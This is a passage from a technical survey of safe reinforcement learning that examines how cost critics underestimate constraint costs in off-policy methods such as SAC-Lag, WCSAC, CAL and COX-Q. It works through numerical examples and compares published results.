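|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 1.5 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the actor's choice of action doesn't depend on predicted cost, so the errors in those predictions average out. As $\lambda$ rises to enforce the limit, the actor increasingly favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the average underestimate grows. If $\lambda$ were updated from these predictions, it would settle near 0.86, where predicted cost averages 15 but the true cost is still 20.

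Real actors follow the critic's slope and do not compare ten separate predictions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, cover this case by reversing the signs in the overestimation argument of Fujimoto and colleagues. From the same starting policy, take one small step that reduces predicted cost, which gives $\hat\pi$, and one of equal length that reduces true cost, which gives $\pi$. Write $\hat{Q}_c$ for the critic's prediction and $Q_c$ for the true cost, both averaged over states. Then

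$$\hat{Q}_c(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \hat{Q}_c(\pi) \;\le\; Q_c(\pi) \;\le\; Q_c(\hat\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ results from the step that reduces predicted cost most, and the last because $\pi$ results from the step that reduces true cost most. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of $\pi$. If the critic's initial estimates are far too high, the conclusion can therefore fail, at least for a while.

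### How Bellman targets spread the error

Training favours actions with low predicted cost, and the cost critic's target includes the predicted cost of the policy's next action. If an earlier action costs 1 and leads to the state with the ten choices, its true future cost is $1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20.8$, but its target averages $1 + 0.99 \times 12.3 = 13.2$. The critic learns the lower figure even if its original prediction for this action was correct.

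The error shrinks only by the factor $\gamma$ with each step back. A hundred steps earlier, about 2.8 of the original 7.7 remains. Errors from different states also add up. If selection lowers the prediction by a small amount $\delta$ at every step of a long path, the total reaches

$$\delta\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 10 for $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

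When the agent takes an action whose cost the critic underestimates, the buffer records the real cost and later updates raise the prediction, but the agent has to incur the cost first. Gao and colleagues note that when the critic overestimates the cost of actions, the errors spread less through the targets because the policy avoids those actions. As a result, the agent also gathers little data that would correct the overestimates.

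One published variant builds the minimum directly into the target. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, give the safety critic for their Lagrangian baselines as

$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\min_{a'} Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

where $\gamma_c$ is a separate discount factor for cost. This critic predicts the cost of one action followed by the safest possible behaviour. That is a sensible way to ask whether the agent can still avoid harm, but it is the wrong quantity for a limit on what the policy itself incurs. If the policy's next action has a future cost of 20 and the safest alternative has 2, the target uses 2. Even a critic without any noise would then predict too little cost for that policy, and noise would lower the prediction further. Theile and colleagues report that their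 own method outperforms Lagrangian SAC, and the baseline's critic may account for some of the difference.

### The smaller or the larger of two cost critics

TD3 and SAC use the minimum of two critics' predictions to curb overestimated reward. Doing the same for cost would worsen the underestimation, because an action would look safe if either critic underestimated its cost. If the maximum is used instead, an action looks safe only when both critics predict a low cost.

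In the ten-action example, with equal rewards and two critics whose errors are independent, the results are:

| Prediction used for each action | Average of the lowest prediction | Apparent distance from the limit | Effect on a $\lambda$ that follows the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 12.3 | 2.7 under | falls |
| Smaller of two | 10.7 | 4.3 under | falls faster |
| Larger of two | 16.6 | 1.6 over | rises |

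With the larger prediction, $\lambda$ increases, but more slowly than it would with the true violation of 5. The prediction is still 3.4 too low because the actor chooses among ten actions and the maximum is taken over only two critics. With fewer actions or a weaker preference for low cost, the same rule could overestimate cost.

Gao and colleagues tested taking the maximum of two cost critics on two simulated navigation tasks, in which a point robot and a car drive to goals while avoiding hazards. They used an on-policy algorithm with a PID update for $\lambda$. The second critic reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to the two networks adapting slowly, so that they tend to make similar errors. Similar errors would weaken the correction, but some bias can remain even when the errors are independent, as in the example.

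Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a second cost critic increased the reward of constrained SAC and TD3 in every comparison they ran, by a margin that varied between tasks. The cost curves stayed similar, so the result is weak evidence about underestimation.

### Why correct rankings are enough for reward but not for cost

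Wu and colleagues point out that a reward critic's estimates can be far from the true values and still improve the policy, as long as they rank the actions correctly. If the algorithm also uses the cost critic to update $\lambda$, the critic's predictions must be accurate enough to compare with the fixed limit $d$.

A cost critic can rank all actions correctly and still let the true cost exceed the limit. Suppose it predicts exactly half of every true value. Doubling $\lambda$ would restore the original balance between reward and cost, but the updates stop raising $\lambda$ once predicted cost reaches the limit. With a limit of 15, that happens at a true cost of 30. If the reward critic had the same error instead, halving $\lambda$ would restore the balance, and the updates could reach that value. A cost critic that predicts 5 too little for every action leaves the actor's gradient unchanged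 at any given $\lambda$, but it raises the effective limit from 15 to 20.

When an algorithm changes $\lambda$ in small steps, a small bias in the predicted cost can move $\lambda$ the wrong way for a time, but a large lasting violation needs a large bias. If the algorithm settles while the critic underestimates cost by a constant 1, the policy exceeds the limit by about 1. Wu and colleagues argue that even a slight error can produce a completely wrong $\lambda$, which exaggerates the danger for such algorithms. Their argument holds the policy fixed, so the minimising $\lambda$ jumps from zero to infinity as the predicted cost crosses the limit. If the limit is 15, predicting 14.5 for a true cost of 15.5 gives a $\lambda$ of zero instead of infinity.

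Updating $\lambda$ from measured episode costs, as OmniSafe does, prevents the cost critic's underestimates from shifting the effective limit. Critic errors that differ between actions still distort the actor's updates, which use the critic's gradient.

### Measured bias

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in plain SAC-Lag on two tasks. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy respected the limit poorly. When they replaced the estimate with a deliberately high one from an ensemble of critics, the policy respected the limit better, which suggests that the underestimation at least partly caused the violations.

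Wu and colleagues expect the underestimation to be worse in off-policy learning, where old data make the critic's errors larger. It also occurs without a replay buffer. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two on-policy algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and the PID Lagrangian method, with average costs over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both algorithms underestimated cost consistently and significantly across several environments. Neither team compared on-policy and off-policy critics under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much replay adds to the bias.

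More recent measurements suggest that rare costs are a second cause. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tracked the bias of the cost critics in several off-policy algorithms on five navigation tasks where the robot incurs cost only occasionally. Early in training the critics underestimated cost, and both training and test episodes exceeded the limit. Noisy selection may contribute, but rare costs could produce the same pattern without it. An untrained network typically predicts values near zero, and it has to learn higher ones from the few transitions that contain any cost. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect on a navigation task with sparse costs, where even their deliberately high estimate did not overestimate cost at first.

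Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. They base this partly on finding that changing the exploration method made little difference on the navigation tasks, although it clearly changed training costs on tasks with a speed limit. This makes exploration a less likely explanation for the early violations. A direct test would correct only the early predictions.

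### Unequal errors on reward and cost

Markowitz and colleagues trace the difficulty to how SAC and TD3 update the actor. Both train it to maximise a learned Q-function, so their policies exploit the function's errors. When the objective contains both incentives and costs, those errors rarely affect both equally, and the agent gives too much weight to one of them. Early experience can reinforce the imbalance. For example, an untrained robot may learn to avoid obstacles long before it learns to reach goals, and then remain too cautious.

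The first experiments used a fixed penalty instead of a constraint, subtracting it from the reward for each contact with an obstacle. They covered 24 combinations of robot, obstacles, task and penalty, with five runs of each algorithm per combination, and measured how much the agent's cost and incentives had changed after 200,000 steps. SAC and TD3 usually collected incentives well only when the penalty was close to zero. Otherwise they tended to give cost more priority than the team's own algorithm, OPAC2, did, and earned much less in total. They were competitive with OPAC2 only where their early balance between cost and incentives was similar to OPAC2's. This pattern fits the explanation, but a correlation between early balance and final reward does not prove that one caused the other.

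The bias made agents too cautious in these experiments, whereas it makes them too bold in SAC-Lag. SAC and TD3 underestimated the total value, rewards minus penalties, on every task with the point robot or the car, but the direction of the bias varied for the four-legged robot. The difference from SAC-Lag may arise because these agents estimated reward and cost together. Taking the minimum of two estimates of the total lowers it, which is equivalent to assuming less reward, more cost or both. SAC-Lag estimates reward and cost separately and takes the minimum only for reward, so the minimum does not guard against underestimating cost.

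Markowitz and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, proposed by Nikishin and colleagues in 2022, is to periodically reset the actor and critics to random weights but keep the replay buffer. Markowitz and colleagues did this every 200,000 environment steps. The new networks can learn from the whole buffer at once, without the bias left by training on the earliest data first. Resets reduced the critics' errors on held-out transitions, and in many cases SAC and TD3 learned tasks they had otherwise failed. Their reward still often fell short of OPAC2's. A reset also temporarily discards what the policy has learned about safety, which Markowitz and colleagues warn may be unacceptable when the costs incurred during training matter.

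The second remedy, OPAC2, changes the actor's update. Instead of following the critic's slope, it samples an action from the current policy, compares its predicted value with the average for that state and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. In the constrained version, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big],$$

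$$A(s,a) = Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s) - \lambda\,\big(Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s)\big),$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are networks that predict the average future reward and cost from a state. An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels in $Q_c - V_c$ if both networks share it. An action with an underestimated cost still becomes more likely, so the selection effect remains, but Markowitz and colleagues describe the updates as gentler and measured much smaller errors. Anyone implementing the algorithm should note that the published pseudocode trains $V_c$ toward the reward prediction $Q_r$, presumably a misprint for $Q_c$.

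The constrained experiments set the cost limit at half of what a fully trained agent incurs when it ignores cost. $\lambda$ was updated at every step from the average cost of the latest training epoch, and SAC and TD3 each had two cost critics. All methods reached the cost target, and OPAC2 earned the most reward in every environment. It matched leading on-policy methods with roughly one-fiftieth of the data.

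SAC and TD3 reached the target, so a biased critic need not cause a lasting violation. The most likely reason is that $\lambda$ was updated from measured costs, so it keeps rising while the policy exceeds the limit, whatever the critic predicts. The limit was also fairly generous, and the second cost critic may have helped. Resets reduced the remaining critic errors and also improved the results of SAC and TD3, so those errors may have lowered the reward rather than caused a lasting violation.

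OPAC2's better results may not come entirely from its actor update. It also encourages entropy in a different way, rescales the estimated advantages $A$ before each update and has noisier gradients, which Markowitz and colleagues suggest may stop the policy from converging too early. On ten control tasks without competing costs, it performed worse than SAC overall and about as well as TD3 or slightly better.

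## Cost critics designed to err on the high side

A critic can add a margin to its estimate to avoid underestimating cost. The margin can account for a lack of data or for randomness in the environment, and each purpose needs a different design.

Suppose an action has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth. With enough data, any good critic predicts the average of 20, but an unlucky episode still has a cost of 200. This randomness is aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose another action always has a cost of 20, but the replay buffer holds few examples of it and the critic predicts 12. This error comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of data.

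Choosing among noisy cost predictions leads to underestimates that come from imperfect knowledge of the cost, not from randomness in the environment. A margin for randomness may happen to offset them, but in a deterministic environment that margin would be zero and the underestimates would remain.

### Worst-Case SAC with a Gaussian critic

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) designed Worst-Case SAC to handle randomness. Their motivating example has two steps, and at each one the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for neither. If the limit on expected total cost is 1.95, a policy that moves with probability 0.9 satisfies the constraint with an expected cost of 1.8, but it incurs a cost of 2, which exceeds the limit, in 81% of episodes.

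Worst-Case SAC therefore limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. At $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary expected cost, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is the average over the worst tenth. If the future cost follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $Q_c$ and variance $V_c$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta))}{\beta}\sqrt{V_c(s,a)},$$

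where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 0.20 at $\beta = 0.9$, 0.80 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.75 at $\beta = 0.1$. With a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5, the estimate at $\beta = 0.5$ is 16. This figure replaces $Q_c$ in the actor's loss and in the update of $\lambda$.

A second network learns the variance from a Bellman equation of its own. Substituting the equation for $Q_c$ reduces it to

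$$V_c(s,a) = \gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_c(s',a')\big] + \text{Var}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The variance of the future cost is the variance that remains after the next step plus the variance due to which state that step reaches, both discounted. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and target standard deviations.

The extra network and its target copy add little computation, but the variance is hard to learn. The original training target, computed from one sampled next step, is $(c + \gamma Q_c')^2 - Q_c^2 + \gamma^2 V_c'$, where primes mark predictions for the next step. This target can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. For example, it is −66 when $c = 0$, $Q_c = 20$, $\gamma Q_c' = 18$ and $\gamma^2 V_c' = 10$. Wu and colleagues found learning the variance this way less stable than taking the variance of an ensemble, and suggest that this instability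 may partly explain why Worst-Case SAC did worse than their own method.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a task in which a point robot drives to a fixed goal near a fixed hazard. The limit was 15, and they ran 300 test episodes across three random seeds:

| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost, worst half | Average cost, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
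| Worst-Case SAC, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| Worst-Case SAC, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| Worst-Case SAC, $\beta = 0.1$ | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lag met its cost limit on average, but its worst 30 episodes averaged 141.8 and account for nearly all of the cost, while the other 270 averaged about 0.1. Every version of Worst-Case SAC met its own CVaR limit, and the two milder versions stayed far below theirs. The version with $\beta = 0.9$ also earned more reward than SAC-Lag, although three seeds are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference.

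The Gaussian assumption may explain some of the excess caution. Take a distribution much like SAC-Lag's, in which 90% of episodes cost nothing and 10% cost 142. Its mean is 14.2 and its standard deviation 42.6. A Gaussian with exactly those two values gives:

| $\beta$ | True CVaR | Gaussian CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.8 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 28.4 | 48.2 |
| 0.1 | 142.0 | 89.0 |

The Gaussian estimate is too high at the mild settings and much too low at the strict setting, which a designer would choose to guard against rare disasters.

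### Worst-Case SAC with a quantile critic

A follow-up by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaces the Gaussian with a network that can represent any shape of distribution. Besides the state and action, the network takes a fraction $u$ between 0 and 1. It outputs $C_u(s,a)$, the level that the future cost stays below with probability $u$. For random fractions $u$ and $u'$, the training error is

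$$\delta_{u,u'} = c + \gamma\,C_{u'}(s',a') - C_u(s,a).$$

The loss weights an error by $u$ if the prediction was too low and by $1-u$ if it was too high. At $u = 0.9$, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an equally large overestimate, so the output settles where roughly a tenth of the targets lie above it. The algorithm estimates CVaR by averaging outputs for fractions drawn between $1-\beta$ and 1. Training takes more computation because each transition yields an error for every pair of sampled fractions instead of a single error.

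Yang and colleagues compared the two critics in a toy game in which an agency sends spies on missions. Riskier missions bring more information but leave more traces, which count as cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so total cost is close to Gaussian, and both critics kept CVaR within the limit. In the other, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, which gives the cost distribution two peaks. In this version, the Gaussian critic met the limit only when $\beta$ was about 0.7 or more, while the quantile critic met it at every setting.

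They then trained both on simulated robots, using a cost limit of 25 and ten seeds. In PointGoal, a point robot drives to goals among hazards, and in CarButton, a car must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles.

| Critic | PointGoal reward | PointGoal cost | CarButton reward | CarButton cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\beta = 1$ (SAC-Lag) | 23.1 | 40.4 | 11.5 | 65.0 |
| Gaussian, $\beta = 0.5$ | 19.5 | 37.2 | 7.1 | 58.5 |
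| Quantile, $\beta = 1$ | 15.5 | 23.4 | 1.4 | 24.0 |
| Quantile, $\beta = 0.5$ | 9.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 | 16.0 |

Most of the improvement occurs without a safety margin for unusually high costs. At $\beta = 1$ the quantile critic estimates the expected cost, as SAC-Lag's critic does, yet the true cost on CarButton falls from 65 to 24. Adding the margin to the Gaussian critic lowers the cost only to 58.5.

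In both Gaussian versions, the multiplier $\lambda$ soon settled at a small value on these two tasks, although the cost was still well above the limit. Yang and colleagues infer that the estimated cost had dropped below the limit while the real cost had not, which would mean that these critics underestimated cost and that the margin for randomness was too small to make up for it. The 2022 experiments do not establish why quantile regression did better. Yang and colleagues suggest that it improves exploration and avoids overfitting, and they leave uncertainty from lack of data to future work.

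### An upper bound from an ensemble

CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian), the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, addresses lack of data directly. It trains $E$ cost critics with the same architecture on the same data, starting from different random weights. If $\bar{Q}_c$ is their average prediction, the estimate is

$$Q_c^{\text{UB}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}_c(s,a) + k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(Q_c^{i}(s,a) - \bar{Q}_c(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

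The critics tend to disagree where data are scarce, which raises the cost estimate, so the actor avoids actions whose cost is poorly known. With plentiful data, the critics should agree and the margin added to their mean should vanish. Suppose four critics predict 10, 11, 12 and 15. Their mean is 12 and their standard deviation is 1.87, so adding $k$ standard deviations to the mean gives an estimate of 12.9 at $k = 0.5$ and 15.7 at $k = 2$. With a limit of 15, only the larger $k$ would raise $\lambda$.

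An ensemble also helps simply by averaging. Return to the state with ten equally rewarding actions, each with a true cost of 20, where the lowest prediction of a single noisy critic averaged 12.3. With four critics whose errors are independent, the lowest estimate averages:

| $k$ | Average of the lowest estimate (true cost 20) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 21.8 |

Averaging alone removes about half of the bias, and the margin removes the rest. But real critics learn from the same transitions, so their errors are not independent. If all four underestimate the cost by 5, their predictions are identical, so the margin is zero and the upper bound is also 5 too low. Rare costs make such agreement likely early in training, which would explain why CAL's upper bound did not at first overestimate cost on PointButton2, a navigation task with sparse costs.

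CAL uses the upper bound in the actor's loss and in the update of $\lambda$, but each critic's Bellman target uses only that critic's own prediction, without the added margin. This stops the margin from compounding. A margin of 1 in every target would raise predictions by up to 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. However, an underestimate can still spread from one state to earlier ones.

Wu and colleagues varied $k$ and found that larger values generally lowered cost in training and testing, but too large a value limited reward. With $k = 0$, the algorithm exceeded the cost limit far more often, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 it never found a policy that met the limit. That version still averaged over the ensemble and kept CAL's quadratic penalty on violations, so those two features were not enough on these tasks. They used $k = 0.5$ by default and 0.8 on one task in which the robot pushes a box.

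The number of critics mattered less. Larger ensembles generally lowered cost, but the gain was modest on the speed-limited Hopper and PointButton2 and clearer on the harder CarButton2. Wu and colleagues used four critics for speed-limit tasks and six for navigation. CAL also makes 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, so on navigation it performs 120 cost-critic updates per step, compared with one in a basic SAC-Lag.

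Too many updates per environment step can make the margin excessive. Li and colleagues cut CAL to one update per step on tasks where each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, because a high ratio of updates to steps quickly made the policy too cautious. In the speed-limit tasks of Wu and colleagues, the cost was instead the robot's speed, which gives the critics a graded signal at every step.

A margin can also come from stored unsafe states instead of disagreement. MICE, which Gao and colleagues built for on-policy learning, adds an extra cost near those states.

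### COX-Q and its mixed quantiles

COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, uses an ensemble of five cost critics, each of which predicts 25 or 32 quantiles of the future cost. Following truncated quantile critics, a 2020 method, the algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles from all five critics and can discard some from one end before using the rest as the training target. It discards the highest values for reward, to curb overestimation, but should discard the lowest for cost.

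If two critics each output four quantiles, (0, 4, 10, 30) and (2, 6, 14, 38), the pooled values average 13. Dropping the two lowest values raises the average to 17. Dropping the two highest instead would lower it to 6, causing the underestimation that the method is meant to prevent.

The published description of COX-Q is inconsistent about which cost quantiles to cut. The main text cuts the lowest, but the appendix describes the critic updates as the same as in the original 2020 method, which cuts the highest. The main text must be right, since the cost critics are meant to err on the high side. There is also an error in the formula for the optimistic cost bound that guides exploration. It adds up the highest quantiles, as CVaR requires, but divides by the total number of quantiles. With the settings for speed-limit tasks, it sums 14 of 25 values and divides by 25, so if every quantile were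 20 and the critics agreed, the result would be 11.2 instead of 20. The divisor should presumably be 14.

The experiments used truncation less than the design suggests. Li and colleagues discarded cost quantiles only on the speed-limit tasks. On the driving tasks they truncated only reward, and on navigation they truncated nothing, because discarding too many quantiles can suppress learning when goal rewards and costs are rare. If the robot seldom reaches the goal, discarding the highest reward quantiles removes most of the evidence that the goal is worth reaching. For cost, most quantiles may be zero, and removing them could sharply inflate the estimate.

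On navigation tasks, COX-Q instead uses a CVaR-based upper bound on cost, as in Worst-Case SAC. Li and colleagues tracked the critics' bias on these tasks. COX-Q's critics underestimated cost early on, but their bias then converged to zero, while the other off-policy algorithms ended up too cautious or remained unstable. Li and colleagues attribute this result to the mixed quantiles. Truncation was off, so the result is not evidence that truncation helps. Pooling the quantiles did not solve the problem of rare costs, since the early estimates were still too low.

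An algorithm with several quantile critics can measure both kinds of uncertainty. The spread between a critic's quantiles reflects randomness, and the disagreement between critics about the same quantile reflects lack of data. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same separation. In COX-Q, the disagreement may be unreliable because all five critics learn from the same pooled target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the critics too alike on unfamiliar actions, where disagreement matters most. CAL avoids this problem by giving each critic a separate target.

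### Safe Langevin SAC

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) returns to a single quantile critic for cost. The actor's loss uses this critic's CVaR estimate at $\beta = 0.5$, and the algorithm updates $\lambda$ using the CVaR of measured costs in recent episodes. "Langevin" refers to random noise added to each weight update of the six reward critics, which is meant to keep them different from one another and away from narrow minima of the loss. The cost critic gets no such noise. When Keswani and colleagues added it there, costs oscillated and training became less stable. The design therefore captures randomness in cost but not the cost critic's epistemic uncertainty.

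Keswani and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the CVaR estimate can be off. If $\delta$ is the root-mean-square error over all quantiles, the error in CVaR is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\beta}}.$$

In the worst case, the whole error is in the fraction $\beta$ of quantiles that CVaR averages. The bound on the error in the CVaR estimate is $1.4\,\delta$ at $\beta = 0.5$, $3.2\,\delta$ at 0.1 and $10\,\delta$ at 0.01, so the estimate is less trustworthy at smaller, stricter values of $\beta$.

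A designer who knew $\delta$ could lower the limit by this amount and be sure of respecting the original one. Keswani and colleagues do not lower the limit, because $\delta$ depends on the unknown true distribution. They argue that $\delta$ is small in practice, since the critic's training loss falls quickly. This is weak evidence, because the loss compares the critic's predictions with targets that include its own predictions, and it can be small even when both are too low.

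Safe Langevin SAC kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all ten simulated tasks, each run with five seeds. SAC-Lag exceeded the limit on four tasks and Worst-Case SAC, which uses a quantile critic, on one. Every method tested, including Safe Langevin SAC, failed to meet a cost limit of 0.1 on a driving simulator. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. If they are right, a better critic would not have helped, because the limit was unachievable whatever margin the critic added.

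### What caution costs in reward

A cautious critic rules out some good policies. If its estimate is never below the true cost, every policy with an estimated cost within the limit does respect the limit, but overestimation excludes some other policies that also respect it. The best remaining policy can earn at most as much reward as the best permitted one, and often earns less. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to their own method.

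A margin that covers lack of data should exclude policies only temporarily. As the policy settles and data accumulate around it, the critics' estimates converge and the excluded policies become available again. In CAL's training runs on Hopper and PointButton2, the spread between critics shrank toward zero, and the upper bound approached the measured cost.

A margin for randomness is permanent, because it changes the problem being solved. If episode costs follow an exponential distribution, the worst half average 1.69 times the overall mean, so a CVaR limit of 25 at $\beta = 0.5$ allows an average of only 14.8. This wastes 40% of the allowance if the designer cares only about the average, but if the aim is to limit the worst episodes, the reward given up could only have been earned by breaking the intended limit.

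The measured effect varies by task. These are average rewards from the tests by Keswani and colleagues, with average costs in brackets:

| Task | SAC-Lag | Worst-Case SAC | Safe Langevin SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,707 (13.7) | 2,846 (10.6) | 3,104 (3.6) |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 2,582 (28.2) | 2,705 (29.1) | 3,004 (5.1) |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,142 (0.3) | 2,995 (7.2) | 5,184 (0.0) |
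| PointCircle | 71.6 (29.0) | 36.4 (10.7) | 46.7 (19.2) |
| PointGoal | 15.0 (20.0) | 5.5 (3.2) | 11.0 (16.9) |

The two cautious algorithms earned more reward than SAC-Lag on Ant and Walker2d, but less on PointCircle and PointGoal, where the robot moves among or between unsafe areas. On PointGoal, Worst-Case SAC had a cost of only 3.2 against a limit of 25, far lower than a CVaR limit would normally require. TD3-Lag earned a reward of 69.6 on PointCircle with a cost of 4.0, so safety there did not require the cautious algorithms' low reward.

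Because these algorithms differ in more than their cost critics, a cleaner test is to change only $\beta$ within Safe Langevin SAC. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75 gave lower costs than $\beta = 1$, whose costs were often near or above the limit. Rewards stayed competitive throughout, so a margin need not lower reward, at least when the rest of the algorithm learns well.

Wu and colleagues also found that cautious cost estimates were compatible with high reward outside simulation. They tested CAL on an advertising platform, where the policy set bids for 47,244 advertisers and was updated only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 226 units of payments, compared with 96 for the next best method. It missed advertisers' required returns in 17% of cases, which is still a high violation rate but lower than the other methods' 20 to 23%. Again, the comparison is between whole algorithms, so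 it doesn't isolate the effect of the cost critic.

The clearest case against caution comes from a small maze that McCarthy and colleagues used. A short path to the goal usually has a low cost but occasionally has one far above the limit. A long path has a fixed cost within the limit, so a cautious agent should take it. When the high cost on the short path was rare enough, Worst-Case SAC took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the critic overestimating the long path's cost. An agent that avoids the long path gathers no data to correct the estimate, so the margin prevented the agent from learning the cautious policy it was meant to favour.

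## Which cost estimate updates the multiplier

To update $\lambda$, an algorithm compares the cost limit with an estimate of the policy's cost. Ideally the estimate would equal $J_c(\pi)$, the expected cost of an episode under the current policy. Measuring this accurately would require test episodes after every update, so algorithms use substitutes that are faster to obtain.

### Three signals in use

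| Signal | What it estimates | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate constraint term, averaged over replayed states | Average cost per step of all the policies in the buffer | Up to the age of the buffer | Says little about the current policy |
| Cost critic, averaged over replayed states | Future cost of the current policy from states that older policies visited | Short for a change in behaviour, long for a change in the states visited | Critic bias |
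| Measured cost of recent episodes | Episode cost of the last few policies | One to many episodes | Noise |

Ha and colleagues used the immediate term, raising $\lambda$ whenever the robot's tilt margin averaged below zero over a replay batch. The loss draws a new action from the current policy, but this has no effect because the margin depends only on the recorded pitch and roll. No network estimates the margin, so the signal has no prediction error, but it can lag behind the policy. Suppose the margin averages −4° over the first 20,000 steps and the policy then improves to +4°. If the buffer keeps everything, the average stays negative and $\lambda$ keeps rising for another 20,000 steps, a third of a 60,000-step run.

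CAL and SGPC average the cost critic's predictions instead. Because the critic estimates the current policy's future cost even from old states, the average can reflect a policy change before an episode ends. This is useful for CAL, which makes 20 updates per environment step and so changes its policy 20,000 times during a 1,000-step episode. But any bias in the critic directly biases $\lambda$.

CAL and SGPC also evaluate different actions. CAL uses the action stored in the buffer, so it estimates the cost of taking that old action and then following the current policy. SGPC starts from the actor's current action, tries small random changes to it, and evaluates a nearby action with lower predicted cost if it finds one. Its estimate is therefore lower than the predicted cost of the actor's own action when the search succeeds, and equal to it otherwise. A lower estimate puts less upward pressure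 on $\lambda$, although SGPC has a second multiplier that pulls the actor toward the safer action.

OmniSafe updates $\lambda$ from the average cost of recent training episodes, and its PID version uses the same average. FSRL provides a function that runs after each round of data collection and can update the multiplier. A measured cost is free of critic error, but it describes the policies that gathered the episodes, including any randomness added for exploration. It also lags behind the current policy, since an average over ten 1,000-step episodes covers 10,000 steps, during which the policy may have changed thousands of times.

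Measured costs are noisy, too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, SAC-Lag's episodes on the PointGoal navigation task had a mean cost of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 24.4. If one policy's episodes vary that much, a ten-episode average has a standard error of 7.7. Averaging 100 episodes reduces the error to 2.4 but extends the window to 100,000 steps.

A cost estimate from a replay batch can also be noisy. The code released with the CAL paper (zifanwu, 2024, *CAL*) sets the default batch to only 12 transitions. If half the states had a predicted cost of 40 and half 10, the average of such a batch would have a standard error of 4.3, compared with 0.9 for a batch of 256. But each update draws a new batch, so these errors largely cancel over many updates, whereas an unrepresentative group of episodes affects every update until newer episodes replace it.

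### Old states in the replay buffer

In *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain why replayed data make it hard to judge whether a policy meets its cost limit. An on-policy algorithm has just run its current policy, so it can add up the costs and compare the total with the limit. Most of an off-policy algorithm's data comes from older policies. Its cost critic can estimate the current policy's cost, but the estimate depends on which states the algorithm averages the predictions over.

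Suppose the limit is 20 and the buffer holds 200,000 steps from an early policy that often drove near hazards. The current policy avoids hazards. From the states it now visits, its future cost is 10, but from the old states it would be 40, because the robot would first have to get away from the hazards. Even if the critic predicts both figures correctly, the average over a buffer with a fraction $f$ of old states is

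$$40f + 10(1-f) = 10 + 30f,$$

which falls to 20 only when $f = 1/3$. The 200,000 old steps are a third of the buffer once it holds 600,000, so this takes 400,000 new steps.

| New steps | Share of old states | Average predicted cost | Effect on $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | rises |
| 100,000 | 67% | 30 | rises |
| 200,000 | 50% | 25 | rises |
| 400,000 | 33% | 20 | none |
| 800,000 | 20% | 16 | falls |

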